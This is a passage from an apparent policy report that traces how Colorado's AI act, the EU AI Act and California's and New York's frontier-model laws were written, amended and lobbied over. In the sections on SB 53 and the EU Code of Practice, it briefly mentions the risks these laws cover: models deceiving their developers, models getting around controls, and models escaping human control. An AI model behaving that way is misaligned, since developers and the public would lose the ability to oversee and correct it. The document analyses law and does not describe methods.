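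They tried and failed in the regular session of 2025. Polis called a special session for that August, partly to try again, but negotiators split over a proposal to make developers and deployers jointly liable for unlawful decisions. Legislators only moved the start date to June 30, 2026, as Werner (2024) records in an update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*, written for BABL AI, which audits algorithms.

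The federal government opposed the act. President Trump's December 2025 executive order singled it out, and in April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. xAI claimed that the act violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and the Justice Department moved to intervene, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy and civil rights. The act's definition of discrimination excluded the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which made it an obvious target for the equal protection claim. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on April 27 a federal court issued a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement during the case.

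After failing for two years to agree on a rewrite, legislators then passed one in less than two weeks. The new bill, SB 26-189, was introduced on May 1 and passed on May 12, and Polis signed it on May 14 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). It cleared its first committee 5 to 0, according to *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026) in The Sum & Substance, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's news site, whereas the 2024 bill had cleared its first committee on a 3 to 2 party-line vote. Talks about a rewrite had begun long before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain why legislators wanted a new law, but the lawsuit and the June deadline probably explain why they hurried.

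### The new act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that uses personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or similar output for decisions about people.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Eight areas | Seven; legal services dropped |
| When software counts | Its output could alter the decision | Its output does affect the decision |
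| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty; older discrimination law applies |
| Risk programme and yearly assessment | Required | Not required; companies keep records for three years |
| Notice before a decision | Normally sent directly to the person | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, correction, and human review if technically feasible | Account of the software's role, correction, and human review if commercially reasonable |
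| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that xAI's case could delay them. The new act repeals the old text on the same day, six months after the 2024 duties were due to start, so the restraining order still mattered after Polis signed the replacement.

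The most important duty the new act drops is the duty to look for discrimination before anyone complains. The rental company in the example would still have to tell applicants about its software and offer those it rejects a chance to correct errors, but it could use the scores for years without checking whether they disfavour disabled applicants. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still protects those applicants, and the new act makes clear that using software is no defence. But a rejected applicant would first have to suspect discrimination, and the act does not entitle her to the main reasons for the decision, though the attorney general has to write rules on what she must be told.

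Legislators also added rules on liability. In a discrimination case, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share, and a developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. A contract cannot make one company cover liability for the other's discrimination, so a stronger company cannot shift its own liability to a weaker one. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, tells clients to review their AI contracts immediately because of this restriction.

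Neither act, in its final form, imposes duties for general-purpose models as such. The 2026 act does not cover a chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. A large developer can probably meet the policy condition with one sentence. An employer that used the chatbot to rank job applicants despite the policy would probably still be covered, because it would intend that use.

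Legislators kept the 2024 act's central idea, the consequential decision, and its division of duties between developers and deployers. They were rewriting the whole text and could have dropped either without added difficulty, so good fit is a better explanation than lock-in for why both survived.

### What happened to the exemptions

| Industry | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Exempt if subject to the 2021 insurance law | Exempt for insurance business, but not for hiring |
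| Banks | Exempt if examined under equally strict rules | No general exemption; one credit notice can satisfy federal and state law |
| Hospitals, doctors and health plans | Exempt for low-risk recommendations that a clinician must act on | Exempt from most duties, but not for hiring |
| Schools | None | May use their existing procedures for student records |

Holland & Knight describes the 2024 act's accommodations for these industries as absent or underdeveloped. That is true of hospitals and schools, but insurers and banks had broader exemptions in 2024 than they have now. The 2024 act exempted an insurer's whole company, so an insurer that used AI to reject job applicants had no duties to them under the act. The new clause exempts only the business that the insurance commissioner supervises, which is a better rule.

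Health care gained the most. A Colorado hospital that uses software to help decide a patient's treatment only has to give a general notice that it uses advanced technology. It must give more detail, including how to ask for a human review, when the software helps decide who gets financial assistance.

### Why the act was easy to undo

The duty of care was easy to remove because hardly anyone depended on it yet. Companies have most reason to defend a rule once they have paid to comply with it. Most had probably not finished preparing when legislators voted, because the start date had already been delayed once and the governor wanted changes. Companies that had prepared lost little, because the act let them follow general risk frameworks that are also useful elsewhere.

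No agency stood to lose from the replacement, either. The attorney general's office would have enforced the old act and will enforce the new one. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the new act and assumed it would require two-fifths of an extra post. California's privacy agency, by contrast, had its own staff and purpose to defend when it opposed the federal privacy bill in 2022. The old act's most likely defenders in business were companies that sell AI audits, because yearly assessments would have brought them customers. If the assessments had begun, policy feedback might have turned these companies into a lobby for the act. In February 2026 Werner was still telling BABL AI's readers that the act was "largely intact".

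The act also had few committed supporters. Of the 17 witnesses at the House committee's hearing in 2024, one supported the bill as it stood. Eleven, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado, wanted amendments, and the state's main labour federation and the Denver chamber opposed it.

Repeal might have been harder if other states had adopted similar laws. Each new adopter would have strengthened the first choice, as with Arthur's competing technologies, because companies that operate nationally have reason to defend a rule that many states share. But the Connecticut bill died in 2024, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar one in 2025, so companies lost no uniformity when Colorado replaced its law.

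Unlike the 2024 act, two older Colorado laws survived. The 2021 insurance law and the 2021 privacy act were already in force, and the new act relies on both. It treats insurers subject to the insurance law as compliant, and it takes its definition of personal data from the privacy act. Nobody seems to have tried to repeal either law, so their survival is weak evidence of lock-in. The contrast with the 2024 act still suggests that a law becomes hard to remove once companies and officials have worked under it, whether it was passed early or late.

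### Did industry win?

EPIC regards the replacement as a loss for the public, objecting that legislators removed "many important safety and testing requirements" and exempted many of the industries most likely to use such software. Companies had wanted a lighter law from the start. In 2024 the Colorado Technology Association sent two witnesses, from the software company Iterate AI and the consultancy Slalom, to ask the House committee for amendments. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet also asked for amendments. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when an industry gets a rule weakened, and in Colorado both the industry's wish for a weaker law and its benefit from one are documented.

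Support for the replacement complicates that reading. Rodriguez sponsored both laws. The 2024 act's two main House sponsors, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, co-sponsored the new one along with several Republicans. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports broad support from both parties. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado, who had asked for changes in 2024, testified in favour.

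Their support for the new act does not necessarily mean they preferred it to the old one. By May 2026 a court had blocked the 2024 act, the Justice Department was challenging it, and Governor Polis had never liked it. EPIC adds that Polis had publicly backed a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Colorado's attorney general opposed. A legislator who still preferred the 2024 act could reasonably have voted for the new one because the alternative might have been no law at all.

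So many forces opposed the duty of care that nobody can tell how much business lobbying contributed to its removal. The health care exemption is a better test of industry influence, because xAI's lawsuit concerned discrimination rules and gave legislators no reason to excuse hospitals from explaining decisions to patients. The hospitals' association had asked for amendments in 2024. But insurers and banks were left with narrower exemptions than before, so the outcome was not simply a victory for industry.

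## The EU AI Act: product-safety and copyright rules applied to general-purpose models

Colorado's senators deleted their chapter on general-purpose models in May 2024, but the European Union kept a similar one in its AI Act, which entered into force that August. The Act binds companies directly in all 27 member states and now governs the most capable models sold there. Its drafters based most of their approach on product-safety laws, such as those for lifts and toys, and tied its main rules on training data to a 2019 copyright directive.

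### How a lift gets its CE mark

European governments once tried to agree on detailed technical specifications for each kind of product, and a single one often took years. They changed approach in 1985, and EU product laws now set only essential requirements, such as that a lift must stop safely if its cable breaks, and leave the engineering to specialists.

In a procedure called conformity assessment, a lift manufacturer tests its design against the requirements, compiles a technical file and signs a declaration that the lift complies. For riskier products, an independent certifier approved by a government, called a notified body, must also check the work. The manufacturer then puts the letters CE on the lift and can sell it anywhere in the EU. National market surveillance authorities inspect products already on sale and can order dangerous ones off the market.

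Most manufacturers rely on harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Authorities presume that a product built to such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer can use another method, but then has to show that it meets those requirements.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) traced much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 decision that set a template for product-safety laws. That template assumes that manufacturers know their products best and should assess them. By contrast, a public authority assesses a medicine before anyone may sell it.

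The proposal's strictest duties applied to "high-risk" AI. This category covered AI in products already subject to safety law, such as machinery and medical devices, and AI used in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and border control. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, would have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and document all of this. It would then carry out a conformity assessment and apply the CE mark, as a lift maker does.

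### Why the Commission used product law

The EU has no general power to legislate on AI, but it can harmonise national rules that would otherwise divide the single market. Product-safety law has long relied on that power. The Commission could also build on current certifiers, inspectors and procedures, and it argued that adding AI to manufacturers' existing checks would avoid duplication. *Recital 46* of the final Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives a version of this reasoning, noting that several EU laws can apply to one product. The Commission had considered separate AI rules for each sector but preferred a single law.

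Industry had some influence on the early debate. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that industry representatives made up two-thirds of the expert group that advised the Commission from 2018, and that members described pressure to drop the term "red lines" from its recommendations. That pressure concerned bans, so it is poor evidence of why the Commission chose product law. Habit and legal convenience explain the choice well enough, since the Commission had run its product-safety system for more than thirty years. David's comparison of an organisation's codes to durable machinery fits that system closely.

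The method suits risks that a laboratory can measure, such as the load at which a cable breaks, better than those that require a political judgement, such as how many mistakes are acceptable in software that assesses asylum claims. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also worried that a law meant to harmonise the market could prevent member states from adopting stricter AI rules. They found that the draft's bans on manipulative AI added little to a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices.

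### A product with no fixed purpose

A conformity assessment tests a product for its intended purpose, and a language model does not really have one. Suppose a software firm builds a hiring tool on someone else's model. Under the 2021 proposal, the firm would have been the provider and would have had to document the training data, which only the model's developer could describe. Because the developer had not intended the model for hiring, it would have had no obligations. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw a related loophole in the ban on manipulative AI, since a seller could offer a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation.

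Governments' first proposed remedy was to extend the product rules. In December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, the member states' ministers in the Council of the EU agreed that many of the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways. OpenAI had told EU officials earlier that year that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for what it called foundation models. More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter against that approach. Most of these firms would have bought models rather than built them, but they feared the rules would drive developers away.

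In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for general-purpose models, with no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were developing their own models. That December, negotiators reached a compromise that would require all developers of general-purpose models to document them and follow copyright rules, and would place further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk".

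The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 500 trillion operations a second, would take about 23 days to perform that many. When the negotiators agreed on the Act's threshold, probably only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini exceeded it, but the research group Epoch AI counted more than thirty such models by mid-2025. This supports Dickinson and Frazier's complaint that such thresholds become outdated quickly, although the Commission can change this one without a new statute.

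Developers above the threshold must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect their models from theft, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. These duties came mostly from the practices of AI companies and safety researchers. The chapter still uses terms from product law. Providers "place models on the market", and meeting standards gives them a "presumption of conformity".

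The outcome is good evidence against strong lock-in. The Council had a text that would have applied much of the product-safety regime to general-purpose models, but the negotiators abandoned it within a year because it suited those models badly. They kept mainly the legal form, which was easy to keep.

### What machinery and medical device makers wanted

The AI Act required makers of machinery, toys and medical devices to satisfy both its own rules and the safety law for their product. Cars, aircraft and marine equipment already had safety laws that gave public authorities a larger role, so the Act's requirements would reach them only through future changes to those laws. Other manufacturers later asked for the same treatment as cars, aircraft and marine equipment.

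Preparations for the high-risk rules fell behind in 2025, when the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In March 2026 the Parliament voted to go further and move all the remaining products to the arrangement for cars.

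Forty-eight trade associations campaigned for that change. *Q&A* (2026), from the digital industry association DIGITALEUROPE, explains that a robot maker would need two overlapping assessments. Only about 20 of the 44 certifiers of medical devices planned to seek approval under the AI Act, so manufacturers might not find one that could do both assessments. DIGITALEUROPE also pointed to a conflict between the AI Act, which requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, and medical device law, which accepts a risk if the benefit to patients justifies it.

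The association estimated that the double system would cost 2.2 million manufacturers €31 billion over five years. It also said a company with 50 employees would pay almost €600,000 at first and €150,000 a year afterwards. The first estimate averages about €14,000 per manufacturer, so the two are consistent only if roughly one manufacturer in a hundred faces the full cost. The burden may be serious for those firms, but it is not typical of European manufacturing.

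Certifiers led the opposition to the change. TÜV AI.Lab, part of the German inspection industry, found that eleven of the twelve product laws at issue had no AI-specific requirements. DIGITALEUROPE replied that the change would add such requirements, and that certifiers wanted to keep "a stream of mandatory third-party assessments". Both points are fair. Certifiers had a commercial reason to defend the Act before its high-risk rules applied, as policy feedback would predict. But consumer groups, German trade unions and European doctors' and hospitals' associations also opposed the change. Hospitals buy medical AI and preferred to keep the duties on its makers.

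VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, wanted at least its own products exempted, and otherwise preferred the original Act to a complicated compromise. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported on 23 April that Chancellor Friedrich Merz had promised to free industrial AI from the Act's restrictions. The member states were still refusing to loosen the rules then, but two weeks later they agreed to exempt machinery and nothing else. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the device makers' association MedTech Europe, attributes the exemption to sustained German pressure.

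The result became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Product | AI Act of 2024 | What its makers asked for | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and aircraft | Own safety law only | | Own safety law only |
| Machinery | Both laws | Own safety law only | Own safety law only; AI requirements due there by August 2028 |
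| Medical devices | Both laws | Own safety law only | Both laws; the Commission may remove duties that overlap |

The regulation postponed the rules for AI in regulated products to August 2028 and those for the eight areas to December 2027. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI features intended only for convenience or better performance, unless their failure would endanger people or property. VDMA had asked for an even narrower definition.

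Carpenter and Moss would find good evidence of industry's intent and action, but the harm to the public depends on what the Commission does next. It must write AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028, when the AI Act would have applied to machinery anyway. If it meets that deadline, workers may lose little protection. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that a gap could lead to deaths, because AI is increasingly replacing mechanical safeguards. There was also a reasonable case for treating machinery separately, since a 2023 regulation already covered some self-learning safety components.

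Device makers have another chance because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices as part of a revision of their own safety law, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. MedTech Europe is now lobbying on that bill. The exception for cars gave other industries a precedent to cite, and device makers can now cite the machinery deal too. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) still calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk AI and that lawmakers only bought time.

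The package tightened one rule that applies to general-purpose models. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the sale of AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can predictably produce such images. American voice-cloning laws mostly exempt tools with other main purposes, but the European ban has no such exemption for general-purpose image generators.

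### An opt-out written before ChatGPT

Copyright entered the Act through the 2019 directive's rules on text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections to find patterns. In 2016 the Commission had proposed letting only research organisations copy works for this purpose. Technology companies, start-ups and libraries wanted a wider exception, and publishers resisted. Under the compromise, anyone may copy works they can lawfully access for mining, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. Under Article 4(3) of the directive, owners of online works can do this by machine-readable means. A newspaper can therefore keep commercial miners away with a few lines of code, but mining is allowed until it does so.

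In April 2023, after generative AI arrived, 42 German associations and unions representing about 140,000 authors and performers called for stricter rules in the AI bill. That June, the Parliament voted to make developers publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Technology companies objected that such lists would be impractical and would reveal trade secrets. The final wording reflects both sides' concerns.

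The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out two copyright duties for developers of general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025 according to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025). Developers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by identifying and respecting reservations of rights made under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The Act excuses most open-source developers from its documentation duties but not from these two. The copyright duties therefore cover many more models than the safety duties, which begin at 10^25 operations of training compute.

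According to Recital 106, a developer must also follow the copyright policy for models trained outside the EU, so that nobody gains an advantage in Europe from looser rules elsewhere. A court may not accept this, because copyright law normally applies only within a country's borders and recitals are not binding.

The Act cites the copyright directive by number, whereas the evidence of borrowing in the American bills was shared wording. It was an open question whether the directive's mining exception covered the training of generative models. The citation supported the view that it did, since a duty to respect opt-outs makes little sense unless training is otherwise permitted. Axel Voss, the German member who steered the directive through the Parliament, has since said that nobody conceived it for generative AI. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the exception did not excuse OpenAI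 for song lyrics that its models had memorised.

Many creators would prefer a rule requiring developers to get permission and pay before using their work. The Act made that rule harder to obtain, because developers have now built their compliance around opt-outs. But the Act did not defeat a strong proposal for such a rule, since the Parliament's 2023 text would have required a summary of training material, not consent. The EU had made the more important choice in 2019, when it adopted the opt-out rule.

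The summary is also less useful to copyright owners than they had hoped. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a large developer lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it collected from the web. That list would probably include a big news site but not a photographer's small website.

### The Code of Practice

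Article 53 lets developers use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Independent experts drafted one with input from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

Companies that sign the copyright chapter promise not to break technical protections when they collect data, to avoid known piracy sites, and to obey robots.txt files. The American judge in the Ziff Davis case treated such a file as only a request, but in Europe rights holders can use one to legally reserve their rights. The promise about technical protections refers to the EU's 2001 copyright directive, which implemented the same treaties that Congress cited when it enacted section 1201. The music industry's rule on digital locks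 has thus also reached frontier developers in Europe, through a different statute.

The safety chapter has little connection to product-safety or copyright law. Signatories write a safety framework setting out how they will assess and limit severe risks, and they send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Several leading developers had already published such frameworks.

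Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach and signed only the safety chapter, which covers catastrophic risk, perhaps because its practices were already closer to that chapter.

Signing the Code has limited legal value. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament noted that the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" across the EU, a status that might have extended the Code to Meta. This chapter still provides for standards, as the product-safety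 method does, but the negotiated Code is being used in their place.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office can now demand information from developers, test their models and order changes. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

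The 2019 directive allowed the Commission to begin reviewing it in June 2026, so the opt-out could change. If lawmakers replaced the opt-out with a duty to ask permission, Article 53 would still require developers to comply with the amended EU copyright law. The AI Act refers to the directive's rule instead of restating it, so legislators could correct both laws mostly by amending the directive.

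## Where the first frontier AI laws got their content

On September 29, 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from models like those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies have their headquarters in California and signed the EU's Code of Practice. New York's governor signed a similar act that December. Older industries had already obtained several AI laws by then, so we can check the text of these two statutes to see whether rules from those laws carried over to frontier models.

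### What SB 53 requires

The act applies to a model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The cluster of 10,000 chips that would reach the EU's threshold in about 23 days would need about 230 days to reach the act's. Later training counts too, so a developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on refining the model would exceed the threshold.

Analysts disagree about how many models this covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs, so no model would meet it. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites estimates that a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had already crossed it. The second account is more plausible, because Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above the EU's threshold,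 which is only a tenth of California's.

Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Brookings puts the number of such companies at five to eight. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The act, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects for the framework, including which capabilities the company would treat as dangerous, how it would reduce the danger, and how it uses outside testers. The company must also explain how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model) and how it deals with models that get around controls while its own staff are using them. It must review the framework every year and, after a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

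The frameworks cover only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

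Every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer probably would not have to report it.

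The act also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a substantial danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold would have to report an incident, but would not face these fines for failing to do so.

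### SB 1047, narrowed and then vetoed

Exactly a year before signing SB 53, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. SB 1047 covered models that exceeded the same compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, guard against theft and build in a way to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to get an independent audit every year and report incidents within 72 hours.

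Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that used $200 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $20 million and then $60 million.

The companies asked for different things. OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate frontier models and the states to stay out. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Meta argued that it would discourage developers from releasing models openly. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. In July 2024 it asked them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to have the state sue mainly after a disaster, rather than enforce precautions beforehand. In August legislators dropped the agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm. Anthropic's chief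 executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, although nothing in the bill dealt with performers. That same month, the union won California's law on replica contracts.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could therefore give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. The same objection applies to SB 53, which kept the compute threshold and added a revenue test. The change in duties better explains why he signed SB 53, which dropped nearly everything that developers had fought. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it lacks SB 1047's shutdown requirement, duties before training, yearly audits, 72-hour deadline and percentage fines. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that critics had also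 attacked SB 1047's new liability for harm and its rule that cloud companies identify their customers.

### The working group and the missing audits

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. Singer, who also works at Carnegie, was a lead writer of the report, so his favourable view of the law that followed is not independent.

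Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. In July, a month after the group published its final report, he rewrote the bill around safety frameworks, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. Its three sponsors, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, were advocacy groups rather than developers or trade associations, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025).

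Later changes both strengthened and weakened the bill. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft that required independent audits from 2030 and counted a risk as catastrophic only if it threatened more than 100 people. The final act lowered that threshold to 50, which made it broader, but dropped the audit requirement. Earlier drafts also let the attorney general update the definitions. Under the final act, the Department of Technology recommends updates every year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

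The missing audits are the best place to look for capture because the state had already written down what it thought served the public interest. The working group warned in its report that "Transparency alone is insufficient", cited the tobacco industry's record of distorting evidence, and called independent verification necessary. The final act departed from that advice, sparing developers expense and scrutiny. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture would still require proof that developers sought the removal of the audits and helped cause it.

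The companies' public positions do not prove that. Brookings reports that Anthropic endorsed the final version of California's law and that OpenAI and Google did not oppose it, although both called for a single federal standard. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The law grants much less than that. It allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal rule on incident reports if that rule is at least as strict as California's.

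### Tracing each element

| Element of SB 53 | Earliest source found | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Strong: same phrase |
| Three kinds of catastrophe | The same order | Strong: same three dangers |
| $500 million in revenue | None; SB 1047 counted training cost | New in 2025 |
| Published safety framework | Companies' own policies, from September 2023 | Strong: the act acknowledges them |
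| Report on each new model | "Model cards", proposed by Google researchers in 2019 | Strong: the act accepts them by name |
| Incident reports | EU AI Act compromise, December 2023, then SB 1047 | Moderate: similar duty, different deadline |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 1047 and California's general whistleblower law | Strong: near-identical clause |
| Penalties | SB 1047 | Weak: much smaller and calculated differently |

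The executive order required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". SB 53 uses the same words. The number has no special scientific meaning, and European negotiators chose one a tenth as large, so California more likely copied it for convenience than because it fit well. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, but the threshold remains in state law, much as the legal definition of butter outlived the margarine tax. This is a mild form of path dependence, because California's legislature can change the number, and the act directs the Department of Technology to seek alignment with any federal definition that suits the act's purposes.

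The order also named the dangers that SB 53 covers, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. SB 53's clause on crimes that a model commits without human "oversight, intervention, or supervision" closely follows SB 1047.

Safety frameworks began as company documents. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish such frameworks, define the level of risk they considered intolerable and explain how they would stay below it. SB 53's list of subjects covers most of the same topics. In the act's findings, the legislature states that major developers had already established frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported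 enough.

The companies had also promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. SB 53 requires companies to write and publish frameworks, but lets them decide whether to stop developing or deploying a model that exceeds those thresholds.

The clearest borrowing from an older statute is a rule protecting employees who report dangers. If an employee shows that such a report was a "contributing factor" in a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". All three phrases, in the same order, come from a rule that California added to its general labour law in 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and other firms.

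Little suggests that California's 15-day reporting deadline came from product law. The EU AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident, and the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices gives manufacturers the same period. But 15 days is a common period in law, and nothing else suggests that the Californian drafters were looking at medical devices. None of the California act's other elements comes from a law that an established industry sought, whether on copying, voices, driving or therapy.

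### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 required safety frameworks. The RAISE Act was another descendant of SB 1047. Its original fines of $10 million and $30 million equal 10% and 30% of the $100 million in computing costs that brought a developer under the act. Singer and Phillips-Robins expected SB 53 to help the New York bill, because supporters could argue that New York should at least match California.

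On most points, though, New York's act ended up no stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators pass agreed amendments to bring it closer to SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions reports that she had wanted fines no higher than a flat $1 million. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. As in Colorado, legislators replaced the original text before any company had to comply with it.

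| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
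| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower clause | No | No | Yes |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |

New York's most important change to the RAISE Act was to remove the ban on developers releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban had applied whatever the company's own policy allowed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* leaves this out and lists the new revenue test, the lower fines and the later start date as the main changes.

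New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, clearly copies from California. It repeats the ten subjects of the Californian framework almost word for word, and also the finding about industry best practice. A few small edits make New York's version firmer. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. A large developer must report on the risks of its internal use of models every three months unless the New York office agrees to another schedule, whereas in California the developer can set another schedule by notifying the state.

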